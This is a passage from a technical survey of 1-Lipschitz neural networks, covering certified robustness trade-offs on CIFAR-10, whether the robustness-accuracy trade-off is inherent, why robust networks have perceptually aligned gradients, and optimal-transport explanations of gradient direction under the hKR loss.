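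With that setting they trained networks to detect eyeglasses in photographs of faces. Accuracy was 96.1% with hKR, 97.2% with the hinge alone and 98.0% with adversarial training. Under a strong attack (Carlini and Wagner's) with perturbations of norm 5, these figures fell to 56.4%, 29.5% and 13.2%. Adversarial training did better under a simpler one-step attack, with 83.0% compared with 64.0% for hKR. These results cover only particular attacks, so they aren't certificates, and the normalisation of the convolutions didn't strictly guarantee a Lipschitz constant of 1.

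Béthune and colleagues used certificates to measure the trade-off. The table shows the results, in percentages, for one CIFAR-10 architecture trained without data augmentation at six temperatures.

| $\tau$ | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 42.9 | 25.5 | 13.1 |
| 2 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 33.0 | 23.1 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 36.2 | 29.3 |
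| 0.5 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 30.4 |
| 0.25 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 33.5 | 29.7 |

The temperature that gives the highest CRA depends on the distance: 2 for 36/255, 1 for 72/255 and 0.5 for 108/255. Lowering the temperature from 8 to 4 barely reduces accuracy and adds 12 points of CRA at the smallest distance. At the bottom of the table, every measure gets worse.

CRA falls at high temperatures partly because the certificates become looser. At $\tau = 8$, the network withstood an attack of size 36/255 on 52.5% of the images tested but could certify only 30.8%. At $\tau = 0.25$, the figures were 39.5% and 37.0%.

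Changing a network's width can shift its trade-off curve. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, wider networks had both higher accuracy and larger certificates. Comparing two designs at a single temperature can therefore mislead, because they may be at different points on their curves.

Current practice builds the target distance $\varepsilon$ into the loss. Brau and colleagues describe a version of cross-entropy that first subtracts an offset, typically $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ for a 1-Lipschitz network, from the correct class's score. A picture then counts as well classified only if its margin is large enough to certify it at $\varepsilon$.

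### What the constraint guarantees about new pictures

Béthune and colleagues also proved that the constraint helps with *generalisation*, meaning performance on new data. As the number of training examples grows, the lowest achievable training loss converges to the lowest achievable expected loss, provided that the inputs come from a bounded region, the training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the test examples, the loss is itself Lipschitz, and the Lipschitz constant of the function class is fixed in advance. The proof also shows that the largest difference between training loss and expected loss, over all functions in the class, goes to zero.

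Unconstrained networks of unlimited size have no such guarantee, because for any training set, some network fits it almost perfectly but has an arbitrarily high loss on new data. The paper acknowledges that fixing the architecture removes this particular counterexample.

The theorem concerns the loss, not the accuracy, and gives no rate. A second result bounds the number of examples needed for classifiers that abstain when $|f(x)| < m$. It uses the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. A 1-Lipschitz score can assign arbitrary labels with margin $m$ only to points at least $2m$ apart, and a bounded region can contain only finitely many such points. The bound doesn't depend on the architecture, so Béthune and colleagues conclude that one can make the network as large as one likes without risking overfitting, if $m$ is chosen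 well.

This is little reassurance for images. The number of points that fit grows exponentially with the dimension, and it exceeds $10^{5000}$ for 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1 with $m = 36/255$. The random-label experiment also shows the problem, since a 1-Lipschitz network overfitted completely while certifying 91% of its training images at this same distance.

Temperature does affect overfitting in practice. At a low temperature, the network needs few examples to reach its maximum accuracy, but that maximum is low. With $\tau = 0.25$, going from 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set to all of it raised accuracy only from 33.8% to 40.6%. With $\tau = 8$, accuracy rose from 37.8% to 62.8%.

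### Is the trade-off inherent?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a problem where no amount of data helps. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 0.95, and $-y$ otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, each weak feature alone predicts the label barely better than chance, but the sign of their average matches it more than 99% of the time.

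An attacker who may change every feature by $2\eta = 0.06$ can shift the weak features so that they have the same distribution as those of the other class. Suppose a classifier wrongly outputs $+1$ on a share $e$ of the unperturbed inputs from class $-1$. Attacked inputs from class $+1$ differ in distribution from unperturbed inputs from class $-1$ only in the strong feature, which is $+1$ with probability $p$ instead of $1-p$. Any set of inputs is therefore at most $p/(1-p)$ times as likely among the attacked inputs, so the classifier gets at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$ of them right. For $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% accuracy then has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% accuracy at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

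The proof is sound, so the dispute is about whether real pictures resemble the constructed problem. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that they don't. The classes in the constructed problem overlap because a normal distribution can produce any value. Yang and colleagues measured the distance between real classes in the maximum norm. In CIFAR-10, the closest training pictures with different labels are 0.212 apart, while the usual attack size is 0.031. For MNIST, the distance is 0.737 and the attack size is 0.1. For SVHN, a collection of house numbers, the distance is 0.094 and the attack size is 0.031, once three duplicate or very noisy examples out of 73,257 are removed.

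If all classes are at least $2r$ apart, there is a classifier that is always right and robust up to $r$. It picks the class with the possible member closest to the input. This is much the same idea as the hills and pits of Huster and colleagues, applied to whole classes instead of a finite set of pictures.

Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. Their measurements support this only as far as the samples represent the classes. Two classes might come very close in places that no dataset covers, though Yang and colleagues reply that such pictures must be rare, since the test sets don't contain them either. Tsipras and colleagues had partly anticipated the argument against an intrinsic trade-off, noting that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, today's networks may get some of their accuracy from brittle features that robust training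 removes.

### What exists and what training finds

The classifier in the proof depends on every possible member of each class, but training supplies only a sample. Yang and colleagues found that robust training methods generalise badly. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was about 93% on the training images and 43.5% on the test images.

Prach and Lampert found the same in 1-Lipschitz networks. With a suitable loss and very long training, a network of dense layers certified almost all of the CIFAR-10 training images at a radius of 1, about seven times the usual test distance, but its certificates on test images were far worse. This is the opposite of the underfitting that Huster and colleagues saw in 2018, and it means that limited capacity does not explain these networks' poor performance on a training set of this size.

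They also proved that too little training data can by itself prevent robust accuracy. In their construction, every coordinate but the last is randomly $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is an arbitrary function of these coordinates. The last coordinate is a tiny number with the same sign as the label, so a classifier can be accurate by using it alone. A perfect robust classifier also exists, because the large coordinates determine the label. But an attacker can set the tiny coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to compute the arbitrary function, which it can learn only from examples of each combination of the large coordinates. For 50,000 training examples, the construction has 23 coordinates and about 4.2 million combinations, so the examples cover at most 1.2% of them. The classifier can only guess on the rest. Averaged over all such functions, every learning method has a robust accuracy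 below 51%.

CIFAR-10 has something in common with this problem, because much of what makes its pictures easy to classify is too faint for a robust classifier to use. Prach and Lampert split the pictures into *principal components*, perpendicular directions ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. The directions after the first 512 together hold about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on them alone reached 85% accuracy. With only the first 16 directions, which hold 72% of the variance, it reached 43%. When they kept both groups and removed the directions in between, ordinary accuracy was 86%, but the CRA of a 1-Lipschitz network fell to 35%, from 62% on the complete pictures.

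Doubling the training set added about 5 percentage points of CRA, while more computation on the same data added much less. Prach and Lampert estimate from the distances between pictures that CIFAR-10 behaves as if it had about 28 dimensions, far fewer than the 3,072 values in each picture. Even with 28 dimensions, a method that stores examples and compares each new picture with the nearest one would need at least $10^{31}$ pictures to bring typical neighbours within a distance of about 1.

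Larger training sets also require larger networks. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves, under certain regularity conditions, that a classifier can fit $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions and remain confident relative to its Lipschitz constant only if it has on the order of $n \times d$ parameters. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that product is about 154 million. The theorem doesn't specify the constant factor, so the actual minimum may be higher or lower, but it grows in proportion to the number of examples.

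## 2018 to 2023: robust networks turn out to have recognisable gradients

Robustness reduces accuracy, but it also brought an unexpected benefit. The input gradients of robust networks often show recognisable edges and outlines, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. This first attracted wide attention in adversarially trained networks, which are not constrained to be 1-Lipschitz. Some of the explanations proposed since apply to any robust network, while others require properties that a Lipschitz constraint does not provide.

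### Gradients that show edges

Tsipras and colleagues, who constructed the trade-off example in the previous section, also trained networks both normally and adversarially on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a part of ImageNet with broad classes such as dogs and birds. On CIFAR-10, the Euclidean version of adversarial training used perturbations of norm up to 0.314. They then displayed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, after only clipping extreme values and rescaling. The adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other visible features, while those of the normally trained networks had no pattern a person could make out.

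Adversarial examples differed in the same way. The researchers repeatedly changed a picture in the direction that increased the loss, allowing much larger changes than those used in training. The result often looked like a picture of another class when the network was robust, but like a noisy copy of the original when the network was ordinary.

Other kinds of robust training have the same effect. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) found it with randomised smoothing. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) reports it for networks that label every pixel of a picture. But most of the evidence is pictures that the researchers judged themselves. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey, notes that a proper test of agreement with human vision would need human subjects.

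Tsipras and colleagues suggested that robust training makes networks insensitive to small changes that people ignore too, which brings the networks closer to human vision. This explains why a robust network responds only weakly to invisible changes, but not why its remaining sensitivity should follow edges.

It is less surprising that ordinary gradients look meaningless, because the usual training loss depends on the scores at the training pictures, not on the slopes of those scores. Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that one can change a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy, as *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) recounts. One way is to add the same function $g(x)$ to every class score. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between scores, so the predictions and the loss stay the same, but the gradient of every score changes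 by $\nabla g(x)$.

### Distance from the decision boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, started from a linear classifier with score $f(x) = w \cdot x$. Its gradient is $w$ everywhere, and the distance from a picture $x$ to the decision boundary is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|_2} = \|x\|_2\,|\cos\theta|,$$

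where $\theta$ is the angle between the picture and the gradient. For a given picture, a larger distance therefore means a smaller angle, and the gradient looks more like the picture (or its negative). They defined the *alignment* of any score $f$ as

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2},$$

which equals $\rho(x)$ in the linear case.

A constant term weakens the connection. If $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the distance is at most $\alpha(x) + |b|/\|w\|_2$, so a large $b$ can put a picture far from the boundary without any alignment.

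The equality also holds approximately for some deep networks. A ReLU network without constant terms satisfies $f(cx) = c f(x)$ for every positive $c$, and differentiating with respect to $c$ at $c = 1$ gives $f(x) = x \cdot \nabla f(x)$. If the network is nearly linear between the picture and the boundary, the distance to the boundary is about $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$, which is again $\alpha(x)$. Constant terms in the layers add a remainder to $f(x)$, as $b$ did above. With several classes, the distance depends on the gap between two scores, but a saliency map shows the gradient of only one score. The gradient of the gap may point in a different direction, which further weakens the relationship between $\alpha(x)$ and the distance.

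Etmann and colleagues tested this on networks they trained with a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient. By varying the penalty, they obtained 16 MNIST networks and seven versions of ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the boundary on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off. For individual images, alignment and distance correlated strongly on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet.

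They attribute these differences to how close the networks are to being linear. On ImageNet, the typical size of the linear term $x \cdot \nabla f(x)$, computed for the gap between the top two scores, grew from about 40% to almost 100% of the gap as the networks became more robust. On MNIST it stayed near 100% until the median distance reached about 2.4, then fell below 50%. The alignment levelled off at about the same point.

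The derivation explains the trend in the medians, but it requires very little alignment at the usual distances. A CIFAR-10 picture with pixel values around 0.5 has a norm of 28, so for a linear score, a distance of 0.314 corresponds to a cosine of only 0.011. About half of all random directions are at least that closely aligned with the picture. Alignment is also an imperfect measure of readability. Etmann and colleagues point out that it depends on how colours are represented, and that the black areas of an MNIST digit contribute nothing to the product $x \cdot \nabla f(x)$, even if the network uses the absence of ink there.

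### The direction of the boundary

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, compared the gradient with the decision boundary rather than with the picture. A linear classifier's gradient is perpendicular, or *normal*, to its boundary. In a ReLU network, the gradient at a picture describes only the linear piece that contains the picture. The nearest boundary may lie in another piece and run in a different direction. The gradient is then perpendicular to the boundary that the network would have if the picture's piece extended further.

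This can't go far wrong if the gradient changes slowly. Let $x'$ be the nearest point on the boundary, and suppose that the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance near $x$. Then

$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x')\|_2 \le \lambda\,\|x - x'\|_2,$$

and for a two-class score $\nabla f(x')$ is normal to the actual boundary. Wang and colleagues argue that robust networks have smoother boundaries, so their saliency maps describe the boundary more accurately. They also derive an approximate bound for one-layer ReLU networks under randomised smoothing, in which the difference between the two gradients shrinks in inverse proportion to the amount of noise.

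To test this, they used several attacks to search for the boundary point nearest each image, then compared the gradients at the image and at that point. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the average difference was 8.48 after ordinary training and 0.41 after adversarial training with Euclidean perturbations of norm 3. For CIFAR-10 it fell from 59.9 to 1.23. These figures partly reflect the length of the gradients, which robust training usually reduces. The researchers evidently did not rescale the gradients to length 1, because two vectors of that length can't differ by more than 2.

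Their comparison with the positions of objects raises a further doubt. In the standard ImageNet network, 47% of the total attribution lay inside the box around the object, whether they took the gradient at the picture or at the boundary. In the robust network it was 60% for both. If ordinary gradients looked bad only because they missed the boundary's direction, the gradient at the boundary should have done better in the standard network. Robust training seems to change the boundary itself. (Averaging gradients along the line between the two points did help, raising the share to 54% in the standard network and 74% in the robust one.)

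### Which features the gradient marks

A gradient can look sensible and still mark pixels that have little to do with the class. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this without human judges. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size and made two new datasets, one keeping only the top-ranked pixels (for example, the top 10%) and the other only the same number of bottom-ranked pixels. They then trained a new network on each dataset and compared the networks' test accuracies. If large gradients mark useful pixels, the network trained on the top-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

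For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the bottom-ranked pixels were more useful than the top-ranked ones whenever less than 40% of the pixels were kept. For adversarially trained ResNets, the top-ranked pixels were more useful, and stronger adversarial training increased the difference. The top-ranked pixels were also more useful for a small fully connected network with standard training on SVHN.

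Shah and colleagues then built a dataset where they knew which pixels were relevant. Each picture contains a handwritten 0 or 1 and a meaningless square pattern, one above the other in random order. Both standard and robust networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted the pattern as well as the digit, while the robust networks' highlighted only the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the standard networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit.

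The gradient marks places where the relevant feature appears in other pictures, an effect Shah and colleagues call *feature leakage*. A simplified version of the dataset makes the cause easier to see. Each input has ten coordinates. The label, $+1$ or $-1$, appears in one of the first five, and all other coordinates are zero. The sum of the first five coordinates classifies every input correctly, but its gradient is the same for all inputs and doesn't show where the label is. They proved that a very wide network with one hidden layer can have the same defect even when it maximises its margin relative to the size of its weights.

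In their experiment, adversarial training with changes of up to 0.35 per coordinate removed the leakage. The sum fails under such an attack because five changes of 0.35 add up to 1.75, more than enough to reverse a label of size 1. A score that ignores values below 0.35 still works, since at least 0.65 of the true label remains. Its gradient is zero at the empty coordinates. Here robustness clearly forces the gradient to pick out the right feature, but Shah and colleagues left open how adversarial training does this in general.

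### Changes that leave the data manifold

Most combinations of pixel values look like static, so many researchers picture natural images as lying on a curved surface in the space of all inputs, called the *data manifold*. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) divide the gradient at an image into a part along this surface, $\nabla_{\text{on}} f$, and a part perpendicular to it, $\nabla_{\text{off}} f$. They argue that gradients become recognisable when a network is less sensitive to changes perpendicular to the surface than along it.

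They prove that for very small random noise $u$, with off-manifold part $u_{\text{off}}$, this relative insensitivity is the same thing as a gradient that lies mostly along the surface. The score changes by about $\nabla f \cdot u$, so

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,(\nabla f \cdot u_{\text{off}})^2}{\mathbb{E}\,(\nabla f \cdot u)^2} = \frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|_2^2}{\|\nabla f\|_2^2}.$$

The theorem alone therefore doesn't explain why robust training should produce such gradients, so Srinivas and colleagues add an argument about training. A penalty on the gradient's squared length is the sum of two penalties, one on each part. Reducing the part along the surface raises the classification loss, because the network needs some slope there to distinguish the classes. The network can reduce the perpendicular part without raising that loss. In a linear classifier with a penalty on the size of the weights,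 the perpendicular part disappears, because the optimal weights are a combination of the training pictures.

They tested this with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using three kinds of robust training at many strengths. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures, estimated the directions along the surface. As robust training became stronger, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell first, while sensitivity to on-manifold noise stayed roughly constant. Beyond some point, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy fell sharply with it.

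They measured how recognisable the gradients were by comparing them with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that estimates how to make a picture more typical of the data. Visual similarity, measured automatically, rose with the strength of robust training, peaked at an intermediate strength and then declined. They found the same decline on a version of ImageNet with small pictures. Too much robustness can therefore make gradients less recognisable, which the linear derivation of Etmann and colleagues does not predict.

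A gradient can lie on the data manifold and still highlight natural-looking background that is irrelevant to the class. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the gradient of the Bayes classifier doesn't highlight such background if the classes allow a clean separation between object and background. In an experiment with the letter A added to MNIST digits, an adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit. This difference was smaller in a standard network.

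This explanation covers more of the evidence than the others, but Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness. They also used a diffusion model as a substitute for the Bayes classifier, and their measurements did not include human judgements of the gradients.

### Training for recognisable gradients

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the question. They trained networks only on unperturbed pictures and added a term to the loss that rewards gradients for pointing in a chosen direction:

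$$\text{cross-entropy} + \lambda \sum_{y} \Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla f_y(x),\, g(x,y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $f_y$ is the score of class $y$ and $g(x,y)$ is the desired direction. The cosine doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so the extra term doesn't directly shorten the gradients.

Nobody knows the correct directions, so the experiments used several substitutes. The simplest is the direction from $x$ to an arbitrary training picture of class $y$. Others point towards the average picture of the class or the nearest picture in a sample of the class. The most elaborate uses a diffusion model to estimate which change would make $x$ more typical of class $y$ in particular.

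The table shows the percentage accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attacks come from AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, so these figures are not certified accuracies.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Euclidean attack, 0.5 | Maximum-norm attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Towards one picture per class | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 |
| Towards the class average | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 |
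| Towards the nearest picture | 80.7 | 42.1 | 7.5 |
| Diffusion model | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
| Adversarial, maximum norm | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |

All four gradient targets made the network far more robust than ordinary training did. On STL, which has only 5,000 training pictures, the diffusion target gave 66.0% accuracy under the Euclidean attack, compared with 46.0% for Euclidean adversarial training. A larger $\lambda$ made the gradients more recognisable and the network more robust.

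Ganz and colleagues conclude that recognisable gradients are a cause of robustness as well as a result of it. But the result for a single arbitrary picture per class suggests a simpler explanation. If the gradient of $f_y$ pointed towards one fixed picture everywhere, the score would depend only on the distance to that picture. Such a score varies smoothly, which could make the classifier robust whether or not people find its gradients meaningful. The better results with the diffusion model show that the choice of direction matters, but not whether it matters because the gradients look meaningful to people or because it affects the shape of the score in other ways.

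### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly tested parts of these explanations rather than compared them. One result concerns the clean backgrounds in many robust networks' saliency maps. If an attacker may change every pixel by $\varepsilon$, the loss can rise by about $\varepsilon\|\nabla \ell\|_1$, where $\ell$ is the loss and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries. Adversarial training in the maximum norm therefore acts like a penalty on this sum, and such penalties tend to set many entries to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) turns this argument into a theorem for two-layer ReLU networks, without assumptions about manifolds or human vision. For Euclidean attacks the corresponding penalty is on $\|\nabla \ell\|_2$, which doesn't tend to produce zeros, so this kind of sparsity can't explain why Shah and colleagues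 also found clean gradients after Euclidean adversarial training.

Wang and colleagues' boundary explanation depends on stable gradients, and the evidence for that stability is mixed. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) confirms that adversarial training makes saliency maps sparser and more stable under random noise, but describes the explanations as sometimes brittle. Combining adversarial training with smoothing of the network's internal feature maps gave more coherent saliency maps.

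*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examines the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a concept. For CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, images sampled from these sets look like noise even when the text is a sensible description. The sets have fewer dimensions in more robust networks. This fits the off-manifold explanation, since an input to such a network can change in fewer unnatural ways without leaving the set.

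Other tests suggest that robustness doesn't bring general agreement with human vision. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found only a weak average correlation between the two, although some benchmarks predicted robustness well. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), 17 of the most robust ImageNet networks agreed with people on 60.7% to 73.2% of judgements about 1,008 images. Disagreement among people limited the possible score to about 86% to 88%, and more robust networks didn't agree with people more. These studies concern categories and internal representations, so a network could do badly on them and still have recognisable gradients. The effect may also be specific to images. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that with other kinds of data, robust features often don't match patterns people perceive.

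### What a Lipschitz limit can contribute

A limit on the Lipschitz constant can make gradients more recognisable only if the network is trained under it. Dividing an ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant after training makes it 1-Lipschitz but leaves the direction of every gradient unchanged, so the saliency maps look the same once rescaled for display.

The explanations of Tsipras and Etmann and their colleagues suggest that any sufficiently robust network will have recognisable gradients, whether its robustness comes from adversarial training or from a Lipschitz constraint. Etmann and colleagues note that Anil and colleagues had already seen interpretable saliency maps in Lipschitz-constrained networks but had not explained them. For a two-class MinMax network without biases, $f(x) = x \cdot \nabla f(x)$ holds as it does for ReLU networks. If the network is also 1-Lipschitz,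 its certified radius $|f(x)|$ can't exceed its alignment $\alpha(x)$. A large certified radius therefore guarantees some alignment, but the radii normally used in tests guarantee very little.

The ten-coordinate example of Shah and colleagues shows why the size of the certificates matters. The score $(x_1 + \dots + x_5)/\sqrt5$ is 1-Lipschitz and certifies every input at a radius of $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.45$, but its gradient is the same at every input, so it never shows where the label is. No linear score can certify all the inputs at a larger radius, whereas a non-linear one can reach $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$, though its gradient must then vary between inputs.

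The boundary explanation requires more than robustness, because it needs a limit $\lambda$ on how fast the gradient changes, and a Lipschitz constraint limits only the gradient's length. For example, the function $|x|$ is 1-Lipschitz, but its gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The signed distance function meets the requirement exactly, since its gradient stays constant along the shortest line to the boundary.

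The off-manifold explanation depends on how the network divides its slope. Under a 1-Lipschitz constraint,

$$\|\nabla_{\text{on}} f\|_2^2 + \|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|_2^2 \le 1,$$

so slope off the manifold leaves less for separating real pictures. A loss that rewards large margins should therefore favour gradients along the manifold, while one that only corrects errors gives the network less reason to economise. Pushing too far towards robustness could still spoil the gradients, as it did in the experiments of Srinivas and colleagues. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, reports that 1-Lipschitz networks can give explanations aligned with human reasoning, and the networks that researchers have studied most for this purpose use the hKR loss, for which optimal transport also predicts the gradient's direction.

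## 2022 to 2023: why a network trained on optimal transport should have meaningful gradients

In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) study 1-Lipschitz networks trained with the hKR loss, which adds a hinge penalty to the Wasserstein objective. They call these *optimal transport neural networks* (OTNNs). They prove that if a function minimises this loss exactly, its gradient at an image lies along the straight line to one particular point of the other class. A year earlier, Serrurier and colleagues had reported only that their experiments suggested this. The explanations in the previous section, which start from robustness, don't determine exactly where the gradient should point.

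### Pairing two classes

Suppose that each class consists of $n$ points and that every point carries a mass of $1/n$. A transport plan is then a table $\Pi$ whose entry $\Pi_{ij}$ is the mass that moves from point $x_i$ of one class to point $z_j$ of the other. Every row and every column adds up to $1/n$, so all the mass leaves the first class and exactly fills the second. The optimal plan minimises the total cost

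$$\sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\,\|x_i - z_j\|_2.$$

The optimal plan does not always pair a point with the nearest point of the other class. Suppose one class consists of $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$, and the other of $(0.9,0)$ and $(0,3)$. The point nearest to $(0,0)$ in the other class is $(0.9,0)$, at a distance of 0.9. But if these two are paired, $(2,0)$ must be paired with $(0,3)$, which is 3.61 away, for a total of 4.51. Pairing $(0,0)$ with $(0,3)$ and $(2,0)$ with $(0.9,0)$ gives $3 + 1.1 = 4.1$, so this is the optimal plan.

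Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022) point out in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?* that there can be several optimal plans. For example, if one class has points at 0 and 1 on a line and the other has points at 2 and 3, both possible pairings have a total distance of 4. A plan may also split one point's mass among several partners.

The hinge term changes the transport problem slightly. If $\alpha$ is the weight of the hinge, a picture whose score falls short of the margin counts $1+\alpha$ times as much in the hKR loss as one beyond the margin. Serrurier and colleagues showed in 2021 that minimising this loss still corresponds to a transport problem, but the mass transported at each point can range from its usual share to $1+\alpha$ times that share. The transport plan can therefore put extra mass on the closest pairs, which are also the hardest to classify.

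### Why the gradient points along the line to the partner

Let $f$ be an optimal score, positive for the first class, and let the optimal plan pair $x$ from the first class with $z$ from the second. Since $f$ is 1-Lipschitz, $f(x) - f(z) \le \|x - z\|_2$ for every pair. By duality, the two sides have the same average over the plan, so $f(x) - f(z) = \|x - z\|_2$ for every pair (up to a set of probability zero). This equality also holds for the hinge version of the plan.

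The rest of the proof comes from Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, who needed it for image generators. Take a point $x_t = (1-t)x + tz$ on the segment between the partners. Then

$$\|x-z\|_2 = \big[f(x) - f(x_t)\big] + \big[f(x_t) - f(z)\big] \le t\,\|x-z\|_2 + (1-t)\,\|x-z\|_2.$$

The two ends are equal, so each bracket must equal its upper bound. The score therefore falls by exactly 1 per unit of distance along the whole segment.

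Now let $u = (x-z)/\|x-z\|_2$ be the unit vector pointing from $z$ to $x$. If $f$ is differentiable at $x$, its slope along $u$ is $\nabla f(x)\cdot u = 1$. Its gradient also has length at most 1, so

$$\|\nabla f(x) - u\|_2^2 = \|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2 - 2\,\nabla f(x)\cdot u + 1 \le 1 - 2 + 1 = 0.$$

Hence $\nabla f(x) = u$. The gradient has length 1 and points directly away from the partner, and walking against it leads there:

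$$z = x - \|x-z\|_2\,\nabla f(x).$$

For a point of the second class, the signs are reversed, so the partner lies in the direction of the gradient. In the four-point example, the gradient at $(0,0)$, if it exists, lies along the line to $(0,3)$, even though the point at $(0.9,0)$ is closer.

### One step to the decision boundary

Suppose also that $f$ classifies both partners correctly, so that $f(x) \ge 0 \ge f(z)$. The score falls by 1 per unit of distance on the way from $x$ to $z$, so it reaches zero after a distance of exactly $f(x)$, at the point

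$$x_\delta = x - f(x)\,\nabla f(x).$$

No other boundary point can be closer to $x$, because a 1-Lipschitz score can't change by $|f(x)|$ over a distance shorter than $|f(x)|$. The nearest adversarial example therefore has a closed form, and the certified radius $|f(x)|$ is exact.

Béthune and colleagues had shown that the signed distance function has the same property, but computing it requires knowing the boundary. The hKR loss requires only labelled examples, and according to its theory, the step also leads towards an actual member of the other class.

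Correct classification requires the classes to lie at least $2m$ apart, where $m$ is the hinge margin, because a 1-Lipschitz score can't rise from $-m$ to $m$ over a shorter distance. Serrurier and colleagues give the condition as $m < 2\epsilon$ for classes a distance $\epsilon$ apart, which appears to be a typo for $m < \epsilon/2$. The hinge weight must also be large enough, as the staircase example in the section on loss functions showed.

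That staircase also shows what happens when a point is misclassified. The point at 76 belongs to class −1 but has a score of 17.5, and its partner at 79 has a score of 20.5. The gradient lies along the line between them, as the theory requires, but the boundary is elsewhere. A step of 17.5 against the gradient ends at 58.5, where the score is still 10. The nearest boundary point is at 40.5, which is 35.5 away, about twice the certified distance. Serrurier and colleagues write that their experiments suggest the boundary result probably still holds when the classes overlap. The proof does not cover that case, because some points are then certain to be misclassified.

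They illustrate the two results with a small network trained to separate two concentric Koch snowflakes. They draw the segment from $x$ to $x_\delta$ for random points of each class, and the segments end on the learned boundary, even around the snowflakes' corners. The drawing doesn't show the partners, so it tests the claim about the boundary more directly than the claim about transport. The problem is also only two-dimensional, so a network can get very close to the optimum.

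### What the loss adds to the constraint

A simple example in the plane separates the effects of the loss and the Lipschitz constraint. One class lies on the line $x_1 = 1$ and the other on the line $x_1 = -1$, with $x_2$ spread evenly over the same interval in both. Points of different classes are always at least 2 apart. Pairing each $(1, s)$ with $(-1, s)$ puts every pair exactly 2 apart, so this is the optimal transport plan.

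The score $f = x_1$ is also optimal. It differs by 2 between partners, and its hinge penalty is zero for any margin up to 1. Its gradient is $(1,0)$ everywhere, so it is nonzero only in the coordinate that separates the classes. From $(1,s)$, the boundary step leads to $(0,s)$, and a step twice as long leads to the partner.

Compare this with

$$g = x_1 + 0.5\sin(100\,x_2).$$

The sine term never exceeds 0.5, so $g$ also classifies every point correctly. But its gradient at $x_2 = 0$ is $(1, 50)$, which lies almost entirely along the irrelevant coordinate. The steepest slope of $g$ is $\sqrt{1 + 50^2} \approx 50.01$, so $g/50.01$ is 1-Lipschitz. This rescaling doesn't change the gradient's direction, so a saliency map would still highlight $x_2$.

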